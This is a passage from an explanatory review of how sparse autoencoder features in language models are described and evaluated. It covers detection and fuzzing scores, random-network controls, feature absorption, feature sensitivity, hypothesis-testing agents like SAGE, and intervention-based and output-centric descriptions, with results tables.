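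Paulo and colleagues point out that if a feature is active on a word only in certain contexts, a test should include the same word in other contexts, but random texts will seldom contain the word at all. They suggest taking inactive texts from similar features, meaning those whose decoder directions are close to that of the feature under test.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports such a test for SAEs of eight language models. For each feature, the scorer had to distinguish up to 50 activating snippets from 50 random inactive ones. In the harder version, the inactive snippets activated a feature whose decoder direction was similar to the target feature's. The table shows the average AUROC for 100 randomly chosen features per model, with Qwen2.5-32B as the explainer and Mistral Small as the scorer.

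| Model | Random inactive texts | Harder inactive texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.723 | 0.641 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.670 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.832 | 0.708 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 |

With harder texts instead of random ones, the score fell for every model, from 0.79 to 0.68 on average. When the explainer and scorer swapped roles, it fell from 0.76 to 0.68. The differences between models also shrank. Gemma-2-9B has the highest score with random texts and GPT-2 one of the lowest, but with harder texts their scores are level. So one SAE may look more interpretable than another partly because its features stand out more easily from unrelated text.

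An accurate description can score low on the harder test if the SAE has split one concept incoherently between two features. Texts that activate one feature will then fit the description of the other, and no short phrase could separate the two.

### Scores for networks that have learned nothing

Researchers often use the average score of many features as evidence that an SAE has found something meaningful. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by scoring features from untrained transformers, the type of network behind current language models. If the average shows what a network has learned, features from untrained transformers should score much worse than features from trained ones.

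They trained SAEs on trained Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several random versions of each model. One version was the model before training. In another, they replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In a third, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each SAE and then scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

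In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The random versions did relatively badly in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues also included a control in which a token got a new random vector each time it occurred, so two occurrences of "river" had unrelated vectors. Features from this control scored close to chance, so the scoring method does not give every feature a high score.

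One possible explanation is that a random network still receives the same vector whenever the same word occurs, so an SAE can learn to detect the word. One feature from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model was active on "trainers" in texts about a tennis club, medical simulators and running shoes. Another was active on "papers" meaning sandpaper, essays and car documents. A language model can easily recognise such a pattern.

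It may also help that random layers keep the structure of their input. Suppose an input vector x is a mixture of a few active features, x = Dz, where z lists the features' strengths and D holds their directions. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

which is the same few features with the same strengths in new directions. A real transformer does more than multiply, and Heap and colleagues found some signs in small artificial examples that random networks can even make their input look sparser. They leave open which effect matters more.

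The trained and random models did differ in a way that the average hides. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ ln pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the activation that falls on token t. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four tokens has ln 4, or about 1.4. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In the random models it stayed lower. Features with high entropy tended to score badly in the random models, but some of those in the trained models had high entropy and high scores. These features respond to many different words and still have a description that works.

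The simplest objection to reading too much into this result is that the scores are correct. "The word 'trainers'" would be an accurate description of that feature, and the score measures whether a description predicts activations, not whether training produced the feature. Heap and colleagues accept much of this. They say that an SAE may be faithfully describing the simple computation that a random network does perform, and they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained models. They dispute the inference from a high average score that an SAE has found learned computations.

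Other studies had found clearer differences between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues could tell a trained one-layer model from a random one using such scores, and Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues answer that their smallest models also show a gap, and that chess differs from language because a useful concept in chess need not be rare. Their study covers only one family of models and one explainer, although the results held when they varied the size of the SAE and the amount of training data.

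Paulo and colleagues ran a different check, using a trained language model and an SAE with random weights. The random SAE's features had a median score of 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, compared with about 0.76 and 0.74 for a trained SAE. So these scores do distinguish a trained SAE from an untrained one.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B but severely limited what they could learn by keeping each decoder direction near its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. GPT-4o mini described 200 features of each SAE, and a separate copy tested the descriptions by detection. The average accuracy was 0.90 for the ordinary SAE and 0.88 for the restricted one. They conclude that a high score isn't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of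 the scores rather than of SAEs.

The restricted SAE is still partly learned. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 in a learned direction. More importantly, the encoder was free to learn, and it determines which texts activate a feature. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder's weights at random values instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. This suggests that detection scores depend on when a feature is active but hardly at all on whether its decoder direction corresponds to anything meaningful in the model, which is unsurprising because the scorer isn't given the direction.

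The scores for individual SAEs are also noisy, and the comparison between 0.90 and 0.88 comes from a single run. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the metrics in SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs. It found that the metrics vary more between repeated runs on the same SAE than researchers assume, and that they are also worse than assumed at telling better SAEs from worse ones.

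One alternative is to compare features with concepts that people have marked in the data. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) does this for images of birds and everyday scenes, and its F1 scores are clearly lower in untrained and random conditions. But like other methods that rely on annotations, it would count a feature for an unfamiliar concept as a failure.

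### One language model grading another

Having one language model grade another may seem circular, especially when both are the same model, as in the study by Heap and colleagues. The two could miss the same things or favour the same style of writing.

The usual reply is that the scorer makes predictions, which are checked against the activations of a different network. If an explainer writes a fluent description of the wrong pattern, a scorer that relies on it will make wrong predictions, and the score will fall. This provides an external check that would be missing if a language model simply rated the description from 1 to 10.

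Habits shared by the explainer and the scorer can still raise a score. The description about "directional movement" worked partly because the scorer didn't read it literally. The explainer that Choi and colleagues trained did much worse with a scorer that hadn't been trained on its style.

Paulo and colleagues found that smaller scorers gave lower scores. For the same descriptions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher simulation scores than Llama 70B, but the two gave similar scores on fuzzing and detection. This is another practical advantage of asking the scorer simple questions.

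The choice of explainer and scorer can greatly affect the scores of some features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also scored the 100 GPT-2 features whose removal did the most damage to the model's predictions. With Qwen as the explainer and Mistral as the scorer, their average AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. With the roles reversed, it was 0.67. Since both roles changed at once, it isn't clear whether Mistral wrote better descriptions or Qwen made better use of them.

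Direct comparisons between model scorers and people are mostly reassuring. In *C²R* (2026), a study of a new way to train SAEs, people did the same prediction task as GPT-5 mini and agreed with it in 97.3% of cases, with a correlation of 0.74. Agreement may be so much higher than the correlation because most of the correct answers were "no", which would make agreement easy. Scores from GPT-5 mini and the larger GPT-5 had correlations of 0.81 to 0.94. However, people and models can agree on whether a snippet fits a description without agreeing on whether the feature makes sense. In the study by Kim and colleagues, sorting features by their scores alone missed 90% of the noisy ones.

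Using a better scorer, or a human one, would not make up for a poor sample. If "2001" never occurs in the test, both a perfect scorer and a careful person will give the description "the years 2000 and 2001" a perfect score, even if the feature doesn't respond to "2001".

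## Testing a description on newly written text

A list of activating examples leaves out texts that fit a description but don't activate the feature. Expert 1 in the study by Kim and colleagues found such a case. Feature 13143 was active on "station", "static" and "Stanford", and seemed to cover every word beginning with "sta" except "state". Feature 13256 was active only on "state". Each feature's descriptions matched its own examples, so the expert noticed the gap only because the program showed the two lists together, which it did because the features' decoder directions were similar. Someone who looked up feature 13143 alone would have had no reason to suspect an exception, but could have found it by typing in a sentence with the word "state".

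### Feature absorption

Gaps like this can result from the way SAEs learn. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a problem they call feature absorption, in which a feature seems to represent a general concept but is inactive in some cases, where a more specific feature takes its place.

They studied first letters because the right answer is easy to check for any word. Their prompts gave Gemma-2-2B a few words with their first letters, such as "tartan" with T, and then a word like "dog" whose first letter the model had to supply. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier based on one direction in the model's internal state at that word. They then looked for the SAE feature whose encoder weights were most similar to the probe's direction.

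In an SAE for layer 3, feature 6510 was the best match for S and detected tokens that start with S with an F1 of 0.81. It did not activate on "short", although the probe classified that token correctly and the model could spell it. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activated instead.

Chanin and colleagues then tested whether feature 1085 also carried information about the first letter. They measured the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other letters. Setting feature 1085 to zero on "short" lowered this difference by more than 6, while the effect of every other feature was well below 0.5. When they first removed the probe's direction from feature 1085, setting the feature to zero no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore represented the fact that "short" starts with S, even though feature 6510 was inactive.

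The cause is the training penalty on activity. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and h the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The model's internal state is s on most words that start with S and s + h on "short". An SAE with two features can reconstruct both states perfectly in two ways:

| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder direction of the S feature | s | s |
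| Decoder direction of the "short" feature | h | s + h |
| Activations on another S word | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Activations on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Total activation on "short" | 2 | 1 |

The S feature needs encoder weights of s − h to output zero on "short", where they give 1 − 1 = 0, while still giving 1 on other S words. If 10% of tokens start with S and 0.1% are "short", absorption lowers the average total activation from 0.101 to 0.100. This reduction is small, but it doesn't make reconstruction worse, so training favours absorption. Training similarly favours absorption in SAEs that limit the number of active features instead of penalising total activation.

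Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of the general concept in a small artificial example, the concept's feature often stayed weakly active. In one case its activation was 0.22, when it would have been 1 without absorption. A test that checks only whether the feature is active would miss this.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in SAEs with more features or fewer active at once. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominates. They also stopped counting at layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by the next layer the model has moved the letter information to another token. The first-letter test is still used, for example in *Tree SAE* (2026), but it covers only spelling, and absorption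 may be more or less common for other concepts.

Dividing a concept between features isn't always a problem. In another SAE, one feature was active on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L", a boundary that a reader can describe. The boundary between "state" and the other "sta" words seems arbitrary. It may also be a case of absorption, but Kim and colleagues report no intervention that would show whether the "state" feature also encodes the spelling.

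### Feature sensitivity

Chanin and colleagues could look for exceptions because they knew which tokens start with S. For most features, nobody has a list of the texts that should activate them. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write such texts. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on texts similar to its activating examples.

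The test used 15 short snippets for each feature, ten with the strongest activations and five chosen at random with a preference for stronger activations. GPT-4.1-mini read the snippets and wrote ten new texts with the properties the snippets had in common. The sensitivity score is the share of the new texts that activate the feature.

Tian and colleagues deliberately left descriptions out of the prompt. If a text written from a description fails to activate the feature, either the description is wrong or the feature is unreliable, and the test doesn't show which. Adding automatic descriptions to the prompt also made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

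The word "sensitivity" is confusing here because in statistics it is another name for recall. A description's recall measures how often the description fits texts that activate the feature, while feature sensitivity measures how often the feature activates on texts that resemble the examples. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 tokens that start with S, and a feature is active on 800 of them and nowhere else. The description "tokens that start with S" has a recall of 100%, since every token that activates the feature starts with S. Its precision is 80%, and the feature's sensitivity would also be about 80%. Chanin and colleagues call this 80% the feature's recall because they treat the feature as a classifier.

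Tian and colleagues scored 2,061 of the about one million features in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Most had high sensitivity, but the correlation between sensitivity and the usual automatic score for descriptions was only 0.24. Of the 1,347 features with a description score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (2%) had 0.2 or less. A good description score therefore usually goes with adequate sensitivity.

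Ten texts per feature is a small sample. A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time, so chance could explain some of the 82 but is very unlikely to explain the 23. Some low scores may have another cause. Eight features with good descriptions had a sensitivity of zero. For three of them, Tian and colleagues suspect that the new texts began with the words that should have activated the feature, leaving no context before them.

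The new texts may have failed to activate the feature because they weren't similar enough to the examples. To check this, people rated 62 of these generated texts and 24 real texts that did activate the feature, without knowing where each came from. They judged 79% of the generated texts and 83% of the real ones "indistinguishable" from the examples. At least one rater was an author of the study, but this is less of a concern because the ratings were blind.

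Average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Absorption also increases with size, so it may be part of the reason, though Tian and colleagues didn't test this. The averages describe relatively easy features, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare ones and any that often stopped being active when they shortened the examples. This removed 51% of features from the smaller SAEs and 79% from the largest.

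### Testing rival descriptions

New texts are more informative when the tester writes them to decide between particular descriptions. The procedure has five steps:

1. Read the activating examples and propose several descriptions that fit them.
2. Write texts for which the descriptions make different predictions.
3. Run the texts through the model.
4. Read the feature's activation on each token.
5. Drop or revise the descriptions that predicted wrongly, and repeat.

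OpenAI used an early form of this in 2023. GPT-4 described a neuron, proposed possible counterexamples to its description, and then revised the description based on how the neuron activated on them. These revisions raised the descriptions' scores. In the same year, Huang and colleagues had a language model write test sentences from finished descriptions, but they used the sentences to grade the descriptions rather than improve them.

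The vision system MAIA extended the idea to a longer series of experiments. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) gave a model that handles both images and text a set of tools for studying other networks. According to a later version of its prompt, in *AnyBottle* (2026), the main tools let the agent fetch the images that most strongly activate a neuron, generate images from a written request, edit existing images and measure the neuron's activation on any of them. The agent writes small experiments as computer code, updates its hypotheses after each one and must conclude after 25 rounds. Editing is especially useful because it can produce comparisons that a photo collection may not contain. If a neuron responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, for example, the agent can remove the bird and keep the branch.

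A text example is feature 24625 in layer 23 of Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. Neuronpedia described it, in short, as English negative contractions with "n't". In *SAGE*, a language model tested that description on new sentences and found that the feature was active on "can't" but not on "won't" or "don't". The example below builds on that result, but its sentences and all the other activations are invented.

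The first round compares three descriptions: (A) any contraction with "n't", (B) only "can't", and (C) inability, however expressed.

| Text | A predicts | B predicts | C predicts | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I can't open it. | active | active | active | 6 |
| I won't open it. | active | inactive | inactive | 0 |
| I am unable to open it. | inactive | inactive | active | 0 |

The first sentence can't distinguish between the three descriptions, because they all predict that it will activate the feature. It is still needed as a control to show that a sentence this short can activate the feature. The second sentence rules out A, and the third rules out C.

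Description B survives, but it is still ambiguous. The feature might respond to (B1) every "can't", (B2) only "can't" that expresses inability, or (B3) "can" with a negation in any spelling. A second round separates these:

| Text | B1 predicts | B2 predicts | B3 predicts | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You can't smoke in here. | active | inactive | active | 5 |
| You cannot smoke in here. | inactive | inactive | active | 0 |

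The first sentence is about a rule, so its activation of 5 rules out B2. The second sentence's activation of 0 rules out B3. After five sentences, the description has narrowed from a class of contractions to one word. Each comparison changes as little as possible. If the second sentence had been "Passengers cannot board without a ticket", its activation of 0 might have been due to the new topic or the missing "you".

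### How much the SAGE procedure helps

*SAGE* automates these rounds, with GPT-5 in every role. GPT-5 reads a feature's ten strongest examples from Neuronpedia and proposes four hypotheses, at least one of them about what should not activate the feature. It writes a text to test each hypothesis, sees the resulting activations, and then accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, refines it or tries another text. A final review may lead to more tests. The final description combines all the accepted hypotheses, so it can cover several meanings of a polysemantic feature.

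The evaluation used 120 features, ten chosen at random from each of four layers in each of three models. For Qwen3-4B, the features came from a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but learns to reproduce what part of a layer computes. The baseline was Neuronpedia's method, which describes each feature from its examples in one step. It also used GPT-5, according to the paper.

*SAGE* reports two scores. For generative accuracy, a language model writes sentences from the description alone, and a sentence counts as a success if its peak activation is more than half the highest activation in the original ten examples. Predictive accuracy, as in simulation, is the correlation between predicted and actual activations on examples the explainer hasn't seen.

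| Model | Layer | Generative, Neuronpedia | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, Neuronpedia | Predictive, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 23 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
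| Qwen3-4B | 11 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 23 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Averaged over the twelve layers, generative accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.59 and predictive accuracy from 0.64 to 0.71. With only ten features per layer, a single feature can change a layer's generative accuracy by up to 0.1, so the results for individual layers are unreliable. *SAGE*'s higher generative accuracy in all twelve layers is more convincing, because that would happen by chance about once in 4,000 times if the methods were equally good and the layers independent.

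*SAGE*'s larger gain is in generative accuracy, the score that most resembles its own procedure. *SAGE* keeps hypotheses whose test sentences activate the feature strongly, and generative accuracy measures whether new sentences written from the description do the same. This score also doesn't penalise a description for being too narrow. A description that included only one of a feature's three triggers could still get a perfect score, because every sentence written from it would contain that trigger. Predictive accuracy better indicates whether a description covers the feature's other activations, and the average gain on that score was only 0.07.

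Selection can inflate such scores further. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026), a study of neurons in vision models, measures how often images generated from a hypothesis activate the neuron. It discards hypotheses that score below average and recalculates the average from the rest, which raises it unless all the scores were equal.

Testing a description on new text can show what a feature does not respond to, which a list of activating examples cannot. Neuronpedia described one Gemma-2-2B feature as mentions of thread safety in programs, especially locks. *SAGE* confirmed that the feature was active on locking code in several programming languages but not on a sentence about the lock on a door. Another description covers "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong" but excludes "Amsterdam" and "hamster". The exclusions make this description harder to read, and some of the others are so dense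 with linguistic terms that a short list of examples might be more helpful.

The procedure uses many more tokens than writing a description once. *SAGE* reports about 26,500 tokens per turn with ten initial hypotheses, whereas the 40 snippets in the standard prompt of Paulo and colleagues contain about 1,300 tokens of text. One turn for each feature of a 16,384-feature SAE would take about 434 million tokens. Starting with more hypotheses improved predictive accuracy only slightly, from 0.648 with five to 0.667 with fifteen.

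### What generated texts miss

A language model that writes test sentences chooses what seems typical to it, so it can miss the unusual cases in which a description fails. Suppose a feature responds to words that start with S but is inactive on 2% of them. The probability that ten randomly chosen S words include at least one exception is

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 0.18

so the test would miss the problem more than four times out of five. A sensitivity of 1 is therefore compatible with some absorption. The calculation also assumes that the model chooses words at random, whereas a real one may keep returning to the same few.

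Tian and colleagues found signs of such repetition. Two generated texts for the same feature shared a run of at least two tokens 27.9% of the time, compared with 18.0% for two real examples. For runs of at least five tokens, the figures were 4.3% and 3.7%, so the extra repetition was mostly in short phrases.

Generated texts may also differ from the data used to train the model or the SAE. In the study by Tian and colleagues, about 30% of the generated texts had five or fewer tokens before the word that should activate the feature, and texts with less context failed more often. OpenAI warned that even its descriptions that scored well on ordinary text might do very badly on unusual text, because they describe a correlation rather than the mechanism behind it.

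One way to avoid artificial sentences is to search a corpus for difficult test cases. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) uses text similarity to find sentences that resemble the activating examples but don't activate the feature. These can reveal that a description is too broad. But a corpus may not contain two sentences that differ by only one word, so newly written sentences are still better for separating properties that usually occur together.

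Neither kind of test is designed to find a meaning that nobody has proposed. If the "can't" feature were also active on the names of Portuguese rivers, all five sentences in the worked example would have given the same results. A tester who relied on them would describe one meaning accurately and miss the other. To find the second meaning, the tester needs real texts that activate the feature, preferably from every band of activation strength, so written tests can't replace activating examples.

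Automated testing also leaves a language model to interpret the results. In *SAGE*, the activations are measured, but GPT-5 decides whether they are strong enough to accept a hypothesis and whether to run more tests. Kim and colleagues point out that errors in these judgements may go unnoticed. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a vision system derived from MAIA that tests its conclusion on newly generated images and returns to experimenting if the results don't fit. This added check catches conclusions that make wrong predictions, but the same system still decides what to test.

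### What a person gains by typing in a text

One expert in the DECODE study wanted to enter custom text to see whether a feature activated, because the fixed examples weren't enough to answer some questions. Neuronpedia lets users do this, which for many questions is faster than reading another page of examples.

A person can also test an idea that the explainer missed. A physicist who suspects that a feature tracks entropy can write sentences that don't use the word "entropy" but describe melting ice, a shuffled pack of cards and a gas spreading through a room. If the feature is active on all three but not on similar sentences about a frozen lake or a sorted pack, the hypothesis has passed a test that may have been missing from the original examples.

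Because the website shows the activation on every token, a test can also reveal unexpected activations. *SAGE* found that a feature for the word "terrestrial" was weakly active on "aquatic" when the two words appeared in the same list of habitats. Testing only single words would not have revealed this. The result suggests a new hypothesis about lists that further sentences could test.

When a feature doesn't activate on new text, the result is harder to interpret than an unexpected activation, because the feature may not respond to the word being tested or may need more context than the tester supplied. The simplest control is to copy a snippet known to activate the feature and replace only that word. If the original still activates the feature and the altered version doesn't, the word made the difference in that context. Repeating the replacement in two or three other snippets shows whether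 the result depends on the sentence.

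## What examples of inputs cannot show about a feature's effect

Activating examples show when a feature is active, but not what the model does differently as a result. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might make the model more likely to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might keep count of the sentences so far. The activating examples would be the same in both cases, and the description "full stops" would be correct in both, so no test of what activates the neuron could distinguish the two.

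Other features have an obvious effect but an obscure input pattern. Paulo and colleagues found one in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, feature 157, which makes the model produce words about reputation. It is active where such a word is likely to come next, as it might be after "the scandal badly damaged the company's". A reader will find little that these texts share, and its description had a detection score of only 0.6.

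Paulo and colleagues define an output feature as one that causes a property of the model's output that is easy to explain in words. To describe such a feature from examples, an explainer has to work out which word is likely to come next in each snippet, which repeats much of the model's own computation. They expect this to be difficult when the model is highly capable. A list of the words the feature promotes would make the pattern obvious.

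### Swapping a neuron's value between prompts

Huang and colleagues, who had measured the precision and recall of OpenAI's descriptions, also tested whether the neurons had the effects that their descriptions suggest. They interpreted a description such as "years" as the claim that the model uses the neuron to represent years. If so, copying the neuron's value from one prompt into another should carry the year across. The test works as follows:

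1. Choose a task that depends on the concept and that the model always gets right, such as completing "The year after Y is".
2. Run the model on a source prompt, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's value.
3. Run the model on a base prompt, "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's value with the recorded one.
4. Leave the rest of the computation alone and read the next token.
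5. Count a success if the answer is 2001, which is right for the source prompt. If it is still 2024, the neuron didn't carry the year.

The share of prompt pairs that succeed is the interchange intervention accuracy.

A concept may be spread over many neurons, so Huang and colleagues also swapped groups of neurons with similar descriptions. They chose four categories, numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together cover about 80,000 of OpenAI's descriptions. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting a sentence about playing the piano into the past tense and naming the capital of Canada.

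For each task, they ranked neurons by the score of the relevant description and swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on up to 100%. They compared these neurons with a random selection and with a selection that favoured neurons highly active on the relevant tokens and barely active on others.

Using descriptions to choose which neurons to edit worked about as well as choosing them at random. Descriptions did better than random selection only for numbers, and even there, choosing neurons by their activation worked far better. Huang and colleagues also found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as expected.

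Activations can still be informative about effects, since the most successful selection was based on them. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations best matched the concept accounted for 80% of the effect. The information seems to have been lost when GPT-4 turned a few examples into a sentence and a score. Part of the problem may also be that a single neuron seldom carries a whole concept, so even an accurate description would fail the test. The experiment predates most work on SAE features, which are meant to collect a concept in one unit and might do better.

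### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues devised intervention scoring to grade a description of what a feature does. The model continues a prompt twice, once normally and once with the feature's value set by hand. A scorer then computes how probable the description is after each text. The score is the average difference:

S = E_x [ E_i log p(z | i) − E_g log p(z | g) ]

Here z is the description, x is a prompt, i is a text written with the intervention, g is a text written without it, and E is an average. Suppose the description is "words about reputation", and the scorer gives it a probability of 0.0004 after i and 0.0001 after g. The difference in log probability is ln 4, or about 1.4. A description unrelated to the effect would score about zero.

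A strong enough intervention would make any feature easy to describe, because the model would produce the same few words whatever the prompt. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare only interventions of the same strength. They measure strength by the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without the intervention, averaged over prompts. It is zero if the predictions are identical. If the model gives two tokens probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 and the intervention swaps them, the KL divergence is

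(2/3) ln 2 + (1/3) ln (1/2) = (1/3) ln 2 ≈ 0.23

Intervention scores can disagree with input-based scores, such as fuzzing, which test descriptions on input texts. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Paulo and colleagues found a negative correlation between an intervention-based score and several input-based ones. Features whose inputs were easier to describe therefore tended to have effects that were harder to describe. Both kinds of score may be right, since some features may mainly recognise input and others mainly shape output. But keeping only features with high input-based scores will probably exclude some like the reputation feature.

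### Describing a feature by the tokens it promotes

Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss a feature that is active in "only way Amazon wins this game", "triumphs on the financial side" and "a full out bidding war". From such examples, an explainer described the feature as representing bidding and offers in a competitive context. The tokens the feature promotes most are "war", "War" and their variants. Together, the examples and the promoted tokens suggest that the feature promotes the idea of war in business and social contexts, as in a trade war or a culture war.

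They tested two ways of finding promoted tokens without searching a corpus for activating examples:

- **VocabProj** multiplies the feature's decoder direction by the model's output weights, much like the calculation behind Neuronpedia's lists of promoted tokens. The explainer sees the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens.
- **TokenChange** runs the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens, once normally and once with the feature set to a high value. The explainer sees the 20 tokens whose scores rose most and the 20 whose scores fell most.

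Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these methods with descriptions from activating examples on about 10,700 features and neurons. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones. The description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the model continued three open-ended prompts, such as "I think that", with the feature set by hand, then did the same with two random features. Gemini had to pick which of the three sets of texts fitted the description, so guessing would succeed 33% of the time. The interventions had KL divergences of 0.25 and 0.5. Swapping the two tokens in the example above takes about 0.25.

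The table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed. Some SAEs were trained on a layer's whole internal state and others on the output of its MLP, the part of the layer that contains the neurons. "Combined" means the explainer saw the evidence from all three methods in one prompt.

| Features | Test | Examples | VocabProj | TokenChange | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, SAE on whole state | Input | 56.6 | 50.1 | 44.7 | 66.6 |
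| | Output | 49.2 | 56.5 | 54.9 | 64.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, SAE on MLP | Input | 50.4 | 20.9 | 22.3 | 55.7 |
| | Output | 35.1 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 48.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SAE on whole state | Input | 30.3 | 18.2 | 21.4 | 36.0 |
| | Output | 71.8 | 64.2 | 72.0 | 71.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, neurons | Input | 85.6 | 71.2 | 74.0 | 86.2 |
| | Output | 36.9 | 45.8 | 43.8 | 41.8 |

Descriptions written from example inputs beat those from the two output-based methods, VocabProj and TokenChange, on every input test. On the output test, the example-based descriptions were barely better than guessing for Gemma's MLP features. For Llama's SAE features, TokenChange only matched them on the output test and VocabProj did worse, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues say that the output-based methods did better on this test across all models. Combining both kinds of evidence helped most for the Gemma features.

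The input scores for neurons and SAE features aren't comparable. An SAE feature is usually zero, so a bad description tends to produce ten zeros and fail. A neuron is nearly always nonzero, so a useless description would pass about half the time.

Better descriptions of the input score only slightly higher on the output test. For the Llama neurons, Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested descriptions by Choi and colleagues, who had generated many candidates and kept the one that best predicted activations. These scored 89.8% on the input test. On the output test they scored only 39.0%, two points more than ordinary descriptions from examples.

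Gur-Arieh and colleagues also read the descriptions of 100 Gemma features that had passed both tests. For 41 features, the descriptions from examples and from VocabProj were similar. For 23, the promoted tokens expressed a more general concept. For another 23, each description covered a different aspect of the feature. One of these features had examples about political events and milestones but promoted tokens about days, weeks and months. For the remaining 13, the two descriptions had no clear relation.

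The tokens a feature promotes can also help find activating inputs that a corpus search has missed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma features that had no activating examples on Neuronpedia and tried to activate each with 1,600 prompts based on its promoted and suppressed tokens. They succeeded for 62% of the features from SAEs on the residual stream but only 9% of those from SAEs on the MLP. In 73% of the successes, the prompt was a single token after the start-of-text marker. Activating on such a prompt shows that a feature isn't dead, but it is weak evidence that the feature does anything in ordinary text.

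Both methods can describe only what the model's vocabulary can express. A feature that tracks a token's position in the text could be important without promoting any particular words. VocabProj is also less accurate in early layers, where most of the model's processing is still to come. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the output test is noisy and that the descriptions depend on the wording of the explainer's prompt.

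### Reading a feature's weights

Liu and Deng identify features from the weights alone, without a corpus or an explainer. They calculate two scores for every token t in the vocabulary:

input score = e · E_t

output score = norm(d) · U_t

Here e is the feature's encoder weights and d is its decoder direction. E_t is the vector that represents t at the model's input, U_t is the weights that produce the model's score for t at the output, and norm is the rescaling the model applies before using those weights. A token with a high input score tends to activate the feature, and the feature promotes tokens with a high output score.

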